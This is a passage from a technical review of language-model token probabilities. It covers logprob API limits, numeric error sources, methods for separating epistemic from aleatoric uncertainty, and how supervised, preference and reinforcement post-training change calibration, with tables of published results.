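$$H_{\text{missing}} \ge \ln\frac{m}{p_{20}}$$

If 10% of the probability is missing and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.2%, the true entropy is between 0.39 and 1.15 nats higher than the reported figure. Adding the midpoint, 0.77 nats, to the reported figure leaves an error of at most 0.38 nats.

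For answers of several tokens, the API shows the alternatives at each step but not how the model would have continued after them. For example, if the model wrote "San José", the log contains the probability of "Salvador" after "San". When the model wrote "Managua" instead, the log contains the probability of "San" but not how that probability would have been split between San José and San Salvador.

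Some models return no logprobs. In August 2026, OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* said that supported parameters vary between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, last active in March 2026, a user gives "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the error message to expect from GPT-5-series models. Another user, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, reports successfully requesting 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with no shutdown date in August 2026.

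Support for logprobs can also depend on which interface a developer uses. Dong's guide shows them working in Google's own interface for Gemini, but Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface produced an error. Because support changes between versions, developers need to test the exact model and interface they plan to use. If a model doesn't return logprobs, outsiders cannot check whether its token probabilities are calibrated.

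### Which errors matter most

The table ranks these errors by how much they can mislead someone who reads the number as confidence in an answer. The order is approximate because the studies used different models and measures.

| Source of error | Size | Can it be removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the wrong token or only the first one | Tens of points, sometimes a reversed answer | Yes, by adding up all forms and scoring whole answers |
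| 4-bit weights | Often small on average, but 7–10 points for a typical two-option answer, and more in very small models | Partly: a new temperature repairs calibration, while more bits or better-chosen sample texts can restore some of the changed answers |
| Logits rounded to BF16 | Steps of up to 3 points for logits near 20 | Yes, by keeping logits in FP32 |
| Order of additions in BF16 | 0.2–0.6 points on average, about 3 in one close call | Almost entirely, by computing in FP32 |
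| 8-bit weights | Almost none on average, but 5% of answers changed in one small model | Yes, by using 16-bit weights |
| Only 20 tokens returned | None for the chosen token, but up to 1.15 nats of entropy if 10% is missing | Only with access to all the logits, though one can bound the error |

The order of importance changes for a system that uses entropy as its warning signal, because the tokens the API doesn't report may then matter more than rounding. It also changes for long reasoning, where a rounding difference of less than one point can lead to a different answer.

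## Whether a token probability can separate ignorance from chance

Removing all these errors would give a developer the exact probability the network computed, but not the reason for it. The fair coin and the unfamiliar Swahili word discussed earlier both have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so any score calculated from the next-token distribution alone, such as the entropy or the gap between the options, is the same for both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, draws the same conclusion about token likelihood and entropy.

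The training loss does little to make a model distinguish ignorance from chance. Wang (2026) explains why in *Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction*. Suppose one context occurs twice in the training text and another 200 times, and in both contexts two tokens each follow half the time. The loss is lowest when the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, because the number of occurrences multiplies a context's loss without changing which probabilities minimize it.

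Wang also trained small character-level models on the text of *Moby-Dick* and *Emma*. In *Moby-Dick*, their entropy predicted no better than chance whether an eight-character context had occurred in training (AUROC 0.49). A 65-parameter add-on trained on the true counts reached 0.76, so the hidden state held some information about familiarity that the entropy lacked. But the add-on's familiarity score was poor at identifying wrong predictions. Entropy did better, and adding the familiarity score to it brought no improvement.

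### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses several versions of a model, all of them plausible given the training data. If each of $M$ versions gives a distribution $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}$$

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of version, or how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which version is right. It is zero when all the versions agree and grows as they diverge. The table shows four versions answering a yes-or-no question, with entropies in nats:

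| Probability of "yes" in each version | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in each of the top three rows, so someone who sees only the average can't distinguish them. The method also can't detect a mistake that all four versions share. If the correct answer in the bottom row is "no", all four are badly wrong, but the epistemic part is zero.

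The versions are hard to obtain because a developer usually has a single set of weights. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a tractable way to estimate the mutual information at the scale of language models.

Training several networks from different random starting weights would take a lot of compute and might not work. Young tested this on a small problem whose true epistemic part was 0.368 nats, as in the third row. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, although the training data contained nothing that could resolve the uncertainty. Hedging lowers each network's cross-entropy loss, so all eight moved toward 0.5, and their predictions changed from the pattern in the third row to the pattern in the first. Young also proves that in linear models with more weights than data, the disagreement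 depends on the size of the random starting weights, which is unrelated to what the data leave uncertain.

Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper substitutes.

### Sampling answers and comparing their meanings

The best-known substitute is semantic entropy, which needs only one model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether two answers implied each other, and grouped them if they did. They added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculated the entropy over groups instead of tokens. If the API returns no probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace the group's probability, with similar results. For example, seven answers that mean Canberra and three that mean Sydney give 0.61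 nats, however the model worded them. Unlike semantic confidence, which uses only the largest group, semantic entropy also reflects how the other answers divide.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the hidden state scored 0.687. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

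The method assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will answer arbitrarily, so its answers will change from sample to sample. It misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. The grouping can also go wrong. When some answers gave a launch date as "1 October 1998" and others as "1998", the judge treated them as different, and the score wrongly indicated uncertainty.

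Semantic entropy removes variation in wording, but it doesn't separate ignorance from chance, as Farquhar and colleagues state. It measures ignorance on trivia questions because each has one right answer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, give the counterexample "Name a city in the UK?" A model that knows every British city would have high semantic entropy here. *MAQA* (2024) confirms the problem, finding that uncertainty scores had a lower AUROC on questions with several right answers than on questions with one.

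The estimate is also noisy. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) found that 30–50% of the samples for short answers were duplicates. They replaced random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable distinct answers, and weighted each answer by its probability. They proved that this gives a smaller error than $M$ random samples whenever the answers found cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the total probability. For ten samples the threshold is 84%, and 23% of their trivia questions met it. The condition is stricter than necessary, and beam search improved several existing scores on average over six question sets. Beam search makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate still can't distinguish a question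 with many good answers from one the model can't answer.

### Using a larger model as the reference

The phrase "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by running the same text through a small model and a large one. If the small model was uncertain about the next token and the large model was nearly certain, they classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were uncertain, they classed it as roughly aleatoric.

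The assumption is that the large model's next-token probabilities are close to the true ones. Uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned therefore counts as chance, and so do the large model's errors in frequent, high-entropy contexts.

Running a large model on every request defeats the purpose of having a small one, so Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the class from the small model's internal vectors. They tested them on text that was not in the training data:

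| Small and large model | Test text | AUROC of probe | AUROC of small model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Code | 0.79 | – |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | – |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Code | 0.67 | – |

The probes were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the results on code and forums suggest that they detected something more general than the patterns of one kind of text.

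The contrast with entropy is smaller than the table suggests. The researchers kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats), so entropy could hardly vary. Over all tokens, the two models' entropies were strongly correlated. The researchers also excluded tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain, and including them lowered the LLaMA probe's accuracy from about 85% to 75%. Even so, the probe detected a difference between tokens with similar entropy, and the next-token distribution leaves out this difference.

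### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

A model's reaction to a suggested answer may also show whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. Ahdritz and colleagues first showed this in an artificial task, training a small transformer on numbered questions with one-bit answers. For half the question types, a random answer stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could in principle memorize it. For the others, a new coin flip decided the answer each time. A marker in each question indicated whether its answer was fixed or changing.

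In the examples they report, the model at first gave each of the two answers a probability of about 50%. The researchers then put a copy of the question and an answer in front of the prompt. This raised the probability of the supplied answer for questions with a fixed answer, but left it near 50% for coin flips. The next-token distribution was the same in both cases until the second request, so the first request alone could not distinguish them.

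For ordinary text, they built one new prompt for each of the small model's most likely next tokens. Each prompt contained the original text followed by that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. If any of these prompts sharply reduced the entropy, they took the original uncertainty to be epistemic. With labels from a larger model, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for its ordinary entropy. It was only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, and the method failed on Pythia, with 0.53 to 0.54. Leaving out the document marker brought the result close to chance, so the method depends on details of the prompt that have little to do with knowledge.

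Others have applied the idea to whole answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts one such method to computer programs. The method samples answers, adds them to the prompt, samples more, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the mutual information between the earlier and later ones.

This score is directly related to the entropy split. Suppose two answers come from the same unknown version of a model. In the first row of the four-version table, the answers are independent, so their mutual information is zero. In the second row, they always match, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. In the third row, they match 82% of the time, which gives 0.22 nats, less than the epistemic part of 0.37. The mutual information between two answers can never exceed the epistemic part, provided the model updates its probabilities on an earlier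 answer as this calculation does.

That proviso is the weak point, because language models have components that copy repeated text, as work on induction heads showed. A model that repeats "heads" only because the word is in the prompt would seem to lack knowledge about a fair coin.

### Disturbing the weights or the input

Adding noise to a model's weights produces new versions of it without further training. Zhang and colleagues add small random changes to the weights of the attention layers, along only a few of the strongest directions in each weight matrix to limit computation. The original model writes the response, and several noisy copies then compute probabilities for each of its tokens. The entropy split gives the epistemic part of each token's uncertainty, which is summed over the response.

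The assumption here is that the noisy copies resemble the range of models that the training data would support. The strength of the noise is a setting, and the result depends heavily on it. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and small noise with standard deviation $s$ in the gap between their logits, the epistemic part is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\,s^2$$

Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the measured ignorance, so the size of this measure means little by itself, though it can still be used to rank tokens. The measure also shrinks when the model is confident. For the same noise, it is about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.999$ than at $p = 0.5$. This matters because *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often gave very short answers in which every token had a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right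 or wrong.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, instead take a finished response and add slight noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's first layer. They repeat this 20 times and measure how much each token's logprob varies. A faster version makes a single change in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response. Both versions assume that a doubtful step depends more on the exact details of the preceding text than a correct step does.

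One of their examples shows what this adds to the token probability. A model had to track football players who swap positions, and it wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. A developer looking for low probabilities would have checked "At" instead of "left". Under a disturbance, the probability of "At" barely changed, to 0.248, while that of "left" fell to 0.696.

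To test the method more widely, Wen and colleagues collected responses that contained a mistake and checked whether the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps that each score marked as most uncertain:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | gpt-oss-20b, science | Qwen3.5-27B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 20% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Noise in the weights | 27% | 26% | – | – |
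| Random noise in the input | 40% | 33% | 26% | 29% |
| Targeted change to the input | 45% | 35% | 32% | 36% |

The targeted change was the best of these in every column and added only 0.28 seconds to a response that took about 13 seconds to write. It still missed most first errors, and its lead over entropy was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B than for Llama. It also picked out steps that were correct by luck. When Llama rewrote the riskiest of the marked steps in correct mathematical responses, the new step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 23% for steps marked using entropy.

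The result reversed for factual errors. In biographies of celebrities, the disturbance scores detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, while comparing several sampled biographies reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts have little basis in the preceding text, so disturbing that text doesn't expose them. Sampling and disturbance seem to detect different failures, so combining them may help. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that combining noise in the middle layers with ordinary sampling separated right from wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems better than sampling alone.

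### Does a single network have a true split?

These methods can disagree about the same token, and there may be no fact about the network that settles which is right. A trained network has one set of weights and gives one distribution. Splitting its uncertainty into ignorance and chance requires choosing a set of versions of the network to compare, and a different set gives a different split.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the inputs. A forecaster who knows only the date can't improve on the usual frequency of rain, so the remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric. With a pressure map, the forecaster can predict better, so part of that uncertainty was missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes of data that overlap when measured by one feature and separate when a second is added. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute.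 *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) extends this to language models, where the same difference between outputs can count as epistemic under one method and aleatoric under another.

Researchers disagree even on how to define aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance). *Position* (2025) describes a dispute over the uncertainty that remains when a model is too simple for its task. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data would help that model, while others disagree because a better model would remove it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that the two labels confuse where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. For instance, disagreement among people who label texts comes from the data, but clearer instructions can reduce it.

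Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept much of this criticism and propose to judge uncertainty by what further information would remove. One has to specify how to score predictions, how the model learns from new data and where the data come from. The reducible part is then the current uncertainty minus the expected uncertainty after learning. This needs no set of versions, so it applies to a single network. For a language model, the simplest case is to put the information $z$ into the prompt:

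$$R = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

When $z$ is a dictionary entry, $R$ is nearly 0.69 nats for the Swahili word and zero for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. If the coin has already landed under a cup, a witness who saw it could remove all 0.69 nats of uncertainty. $R$ depends on what information is available, which makes it useful to a developer deciding whether a particular search is worth running.

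The reply is convincing for that purpose, but it doesn't restore the older idea that a single number can measure the epistemic uncertainty in each answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the mutual information from the standard split can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Young gives an example in which more data from the usual source raises the epistemic part from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. Calibration tests can't detect the problem, because a model that assigns 50% probability to a fact it has no way to learn is perfectly calibrated.

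A fall in entropy must also come from true information to count as a gain in knowledge. In the artificial task with fixed answers, the model moved toward the supplied answer whether or not it was correct.

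## What post-training does to token probabilities

Post-training can also lower a model's entropy without adding knowledge. The clearest case is reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which developers use to train models that reason at length. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program scores each one as right (1) or wrong (0), regardless of how confident the model was. Training then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average.

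### Why a reward for correct answers raises confidence

As the comparison of scoring rules showed, a model that earns a point for each correct answer does best by always giving the likelier one. Training moves it there gradually. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If it gives A a probability of $p$, its average reward is $0.4 + 0.2\,p$. Training changes $p$ by widening or narrowing the gap between the two logits. The slope of the average reward with respect to this gap is $0.2\,p(1-p)$. For the cross-entropy loss, the corresponding push is $0.6 - p$:

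| Probability given to A | Push from cross-entropy | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.032 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | +0.002 |

Cross-entropy widens the gap until A reaches 60% and narrows it beyond that point. The reward keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly.

Developers can limit this with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this penalty as typical when models learn from human preferences. In the earlier calculation, a penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ let a model move from a calibrated 0.60 to 0.80. With $\beta = 1$ it would stop at 0.65, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it would reach 0.99. Only a strong penalty keeps the model near calibration, but it also limits how much the model can improve. Several of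 the experiments below used no penalty.

Direct preference optimization has a similar penalty built into its formula but can still produce extreme probabilities. It trains on pairs of responses, and its loss depends only on how much the preferred response's log probability has risen relative to the other's since training began. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) explains that this fits the probability that people prefer a response, not the probability of the response itself. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the gap between their log probabilities has shifted by $0.41/\beta$ in A's favor. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began at even odds between the two would end at 98% for A. If a pair has only one rating, its loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

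*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that, without a penalty or a bonus for entropy, the best solution puts all probability on a single correct response. The paper's detailed proof supports a weaker claim, because any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same reward. A model that always answered correctly could still spread probability over many wordings, and its certainty about the meaning would be justified. The overconfidence comes from questions that the model treats alike even though their answers differ, as in the example above.

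Reasoning also raises the answer's probability, because a model has usually stated its conclusion before it writes the final answer, and the answer token only repeats it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, before reinforcement learning, models gave the final decision token a probability above 0.99 in between 97.6% and 99.9% of sampled responses on one question set, whether or not the decision was right. Rewarding correct answers could not restore calibration there because there were almost no responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

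### How far confidence rises

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a correctness reward and no penalty. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The score is the probability of the whole response, presumably corrected for length, since the raw product over a thousand tokens would be close to zero. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

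| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Overconfidence measure | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The overconfidence measure includes only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the paper's formula, it cannot exceed the ECE, but the reported figures do, so they are probably averages over only the answers in those bins. If so, the overconfident answers became about five points more overconfident, while the ECE fell because the model solved more problems. The rise to 0.98 must also come from a different measurement, because an average confidence of 0.98 at 60.4% accuracy would mean an ECE of at least 0.376.

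The fall in AUROC matters more to a developer than the change of scale, which a new temperature might correct. But on each of three programming benchmarks, the same kind of training raised AUROC, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

The effect is clearer in the probability of the answer alone. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63.0% of the time, and the average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. The AUROC was still 0.72, but it fell to 0.60 on six unfamiliar question sets. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained two models on mathematics and tested them on other reasoning tasks and factual questions. On those tests, the answer's token probability was no better than chance at ranking right answers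 above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.50 for Qwen3-8B. So the useful ranking that earlier studies found in chat models can disappear when a model trained to reason is tested on a new kind of question.

Tülu 3 is a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so researchers can track the change through the process. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that wrong answers given with high confidence made up about 0.3% of cases in the base model, 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.79% after preference training and 3.83% after reinforcement learning. These figures rise whenever more answers meet the threshold for high confidence, so they don't show what share of the confident answers were wrong. But they suggest that supervised fine-tuning can add overconfidence too, despite its proper loss.

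The chat format may explain part of that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt attributes it to them than when it attributes the same answer to the user.

### Three objectives on the same data

Xie and colleagues compared the objectives directly by training copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on identical data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, after rescaling the probabilities of the allowed labels to sum to one. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

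| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the second row shows that later training with cross-entropy can repair calibration. On trivia questions without supporting text, supervised fine-tuning also raised the share of the model's confidence scores between 0.1 and 0.9 from about 6% to about 82%.

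Xie and colleagues describe the two reward-based methods as degrading confidence, which is true in comparison with supervised fine-tuning. However, both methods had a lower calibration error than the starting model, partly because accuracy rose, and only preference optimization made the ranking worse. The supervised model learned calibration from examples labelled with whether its own answers were right, which ordinary fine-tuning would not provide. Its result therefore doesn't show that any supervised training restores calibration.

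### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can be useful at one point in a response and misleading at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same mixture of mathematics problems for each:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger teacher model.
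- In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct final answer.
- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

Their confidence score measures how peaked the distribution is, whichever token the model chooses. It averages the logprobs of the $k$ most likely tokens and reverses the sign:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

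With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The less likely tokens strongly affect the score. Changing the first set to 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 raises it to 3.63, even though the leading token's probability stays the same. The results therefore describe the shape of the distribution and may not hold for the chosen token's probability.

Li and colleagues first computed the score before the model had written anything and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of many sampled answers was right. Then they averaged the score over each finished response, kept the most confident 10% of responses and took the most common answer among those. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

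| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all responses | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning ranked difficulty worse than chance on all four sets. The model tended to be more confident at the start on problems it went on to fail. An AUROC of 0.320 is still informative, since reversing the score would give 0.680, the best in the column. But a developer would need labelled problems to discover that the score has to be reversed, and the reversal might not hold on other tasks.

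Yet the same model's confidence was the most useful when measured over finished responses. Filtering raised its average accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered that of the other two trained models. More than half of the gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. On the 500-problem set, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.7%, a smaller gain but one less likely to be due to chance. Taking only the most confident response gave 56.9% accuracy, slightly worse than an ordinary vote.

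These differences arise because the part of a response where confidence is a reliable sign of correctness varies between models. In the supervised model, correct responses had higher confidence than wrong ones almost throughout, and the gap widened near the final answer. But the averages for whole responses overlapped heavily, which explains why filtering did not help. After reinforcement learning, confidence was about the same for right and wrong responses at first and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, confidence was informative early on, but later the wrong responses had higher confidence than the right ones.

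These changes in token probabilities affect decisions made while the model is still writing. Li and colleagues tested a rule that stops a response when the model's recent confidence falls too low. On AIME 2024, cutting the supervised model's token use to 30% of the original raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy peaked at 25.1% with half the tokens and fell to 22.9% with 30%, probably because the rule stopped responses before their confidence was informative.

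They then used confidence only from the region where it had proved reliable, which was the last 40% of the text for reinforcement learning and the first 60% for distillation. A vote among the reinforcement-learning model's most confident 5% of responses then reached 63.5% accuracy. The distilled model's filtered vote also improved but remained less accurate than an ordinary vote. They chose the regions using AIME 2024, one of the four test sets. A live system could also only estimate where "the first 60%" ends, because that depends on the length of the finished response. All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems, so the pattern may differ for other models and tasks.

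Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that a model's confidence before reasoning and its confidence afterwards estimate different things, so the two should differ. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its confidence should be 75% before every attempt. Afterwards, it should be high for the six right answers and low for the two wrong ones. They trained models to state both numbers, each with its own target. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the calibration error on a mathematics benchmark by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single number.

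### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The most direct repair is to include confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and used the Brier score as a penalty. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This average is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, so the model still gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

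The choice of scoring rule matters because a logarithmic penalty can favor wrong answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would score $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0.

On the questions about several paragraphs, the new reward lowered the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward. On the unfamiliar question sets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The new reward corrects the confidence that the model writes but not the token probability of its answer, so a developer who logs only that probability would not benefit.

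In theory, the Brier term does not reduce accuracy, but Ma and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training when an overconfident model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, because lowering its confidence then also lowers the probability of right answers. To avoid this, they apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Averaged over their five benchmarks, accuracy was 60.8% with separate rewards and 56.5% with the combined one, while calibration errors were similar (0.128 and 0.139).

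Another weakness is that stated confidence hardly varies. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before reinforcement learning. Training with the Brier reward lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

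One explanation for the problem is sampling. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers the model writes, and it adjusts each number's probability in proportion to how often that number occurs. If a model almost never writes "0.3", it gets almost no signal that 0.3 would have been better.

Their solution is to do a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

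### Two tokens reserved for confidence

Reading the confidence from a probability avoids sampling altogether. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, added two tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B, one for high and one for low confidence. After giving its answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, the model reaches a fixed slot. The confidence is the first token's share of the probability that the two tokens have there:

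$$c = \frac{p_{\text{high}}}{p_{\text{high}} + p_{\text{low}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})}}$$

Logits of 3 and 1, for example, give a confidence of 0.88. Because $c$ varies smoothly with the logits, training can adjust it directly by reducing its squared distance from a target. The target is again halfway between the response's correctness and the group's average correctness. The correctness reward is still used to train the answer, with more weight on responses whose outcome differed from the model's confidence.

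Fan and colleagues compared this method with the earlier rewards on mathematics and programming. The last two columns show each model's results on the subject it was not trained on.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE | Programming: accuracy, ECE | ECE on programming after mathematics training | ECE on mathematics after programming training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.6%, 0.199 | 58.1%, 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.335 |
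| Added Brier reward | 68.2%, 0.159 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.170 |
| Separate rewards | 72.2%, 0.217 | 57.6%, 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.205 |
| Reserved tokens | 75.2%, 0.103 | 60.0%, 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.117 |

The reserved tokens had the lowest calibration error in every column. On the unfamiliar subject, their error was well below the other methods', although accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward alone. The gain in accuracy on the familiar subjects seems to come largely from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. In a single run without that weight, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% in programming.

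Fan and colleagues also kept the correctness-only training but added a small separate output trained to predict whether each answer was right. In mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.902 and a calibration error of 0.106, so the network still contained plenty of information about errors after reinforcement learning, even though the model's stated confidence conveyed it poorly. Damani and colleagues found much less information on their questions, with an AUROC of only 0.55 for a linear probe of the last layer. The separate output may have done better because it came after the written analysis of possible mistakes, but the two studies also differ in their models and tasks.

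### Is the architecture to blame?

One of Fan and colleagues' variants separates the objective from the architecture almost completely. They kept the two reserved tokens, the network and the output layer, but trained the confidence only through a reward, without adjusting it directly toward a target. The calibration error rose from 0.094 to 0.262 in mathematics and from 0.052 to 0.187 in programming. The comparison by Xie and colleagues also suggests that the objective affects calibration, as does the earlier result that preference training damaged the calibration of Mistral 7B but imitation of example conversations did not.

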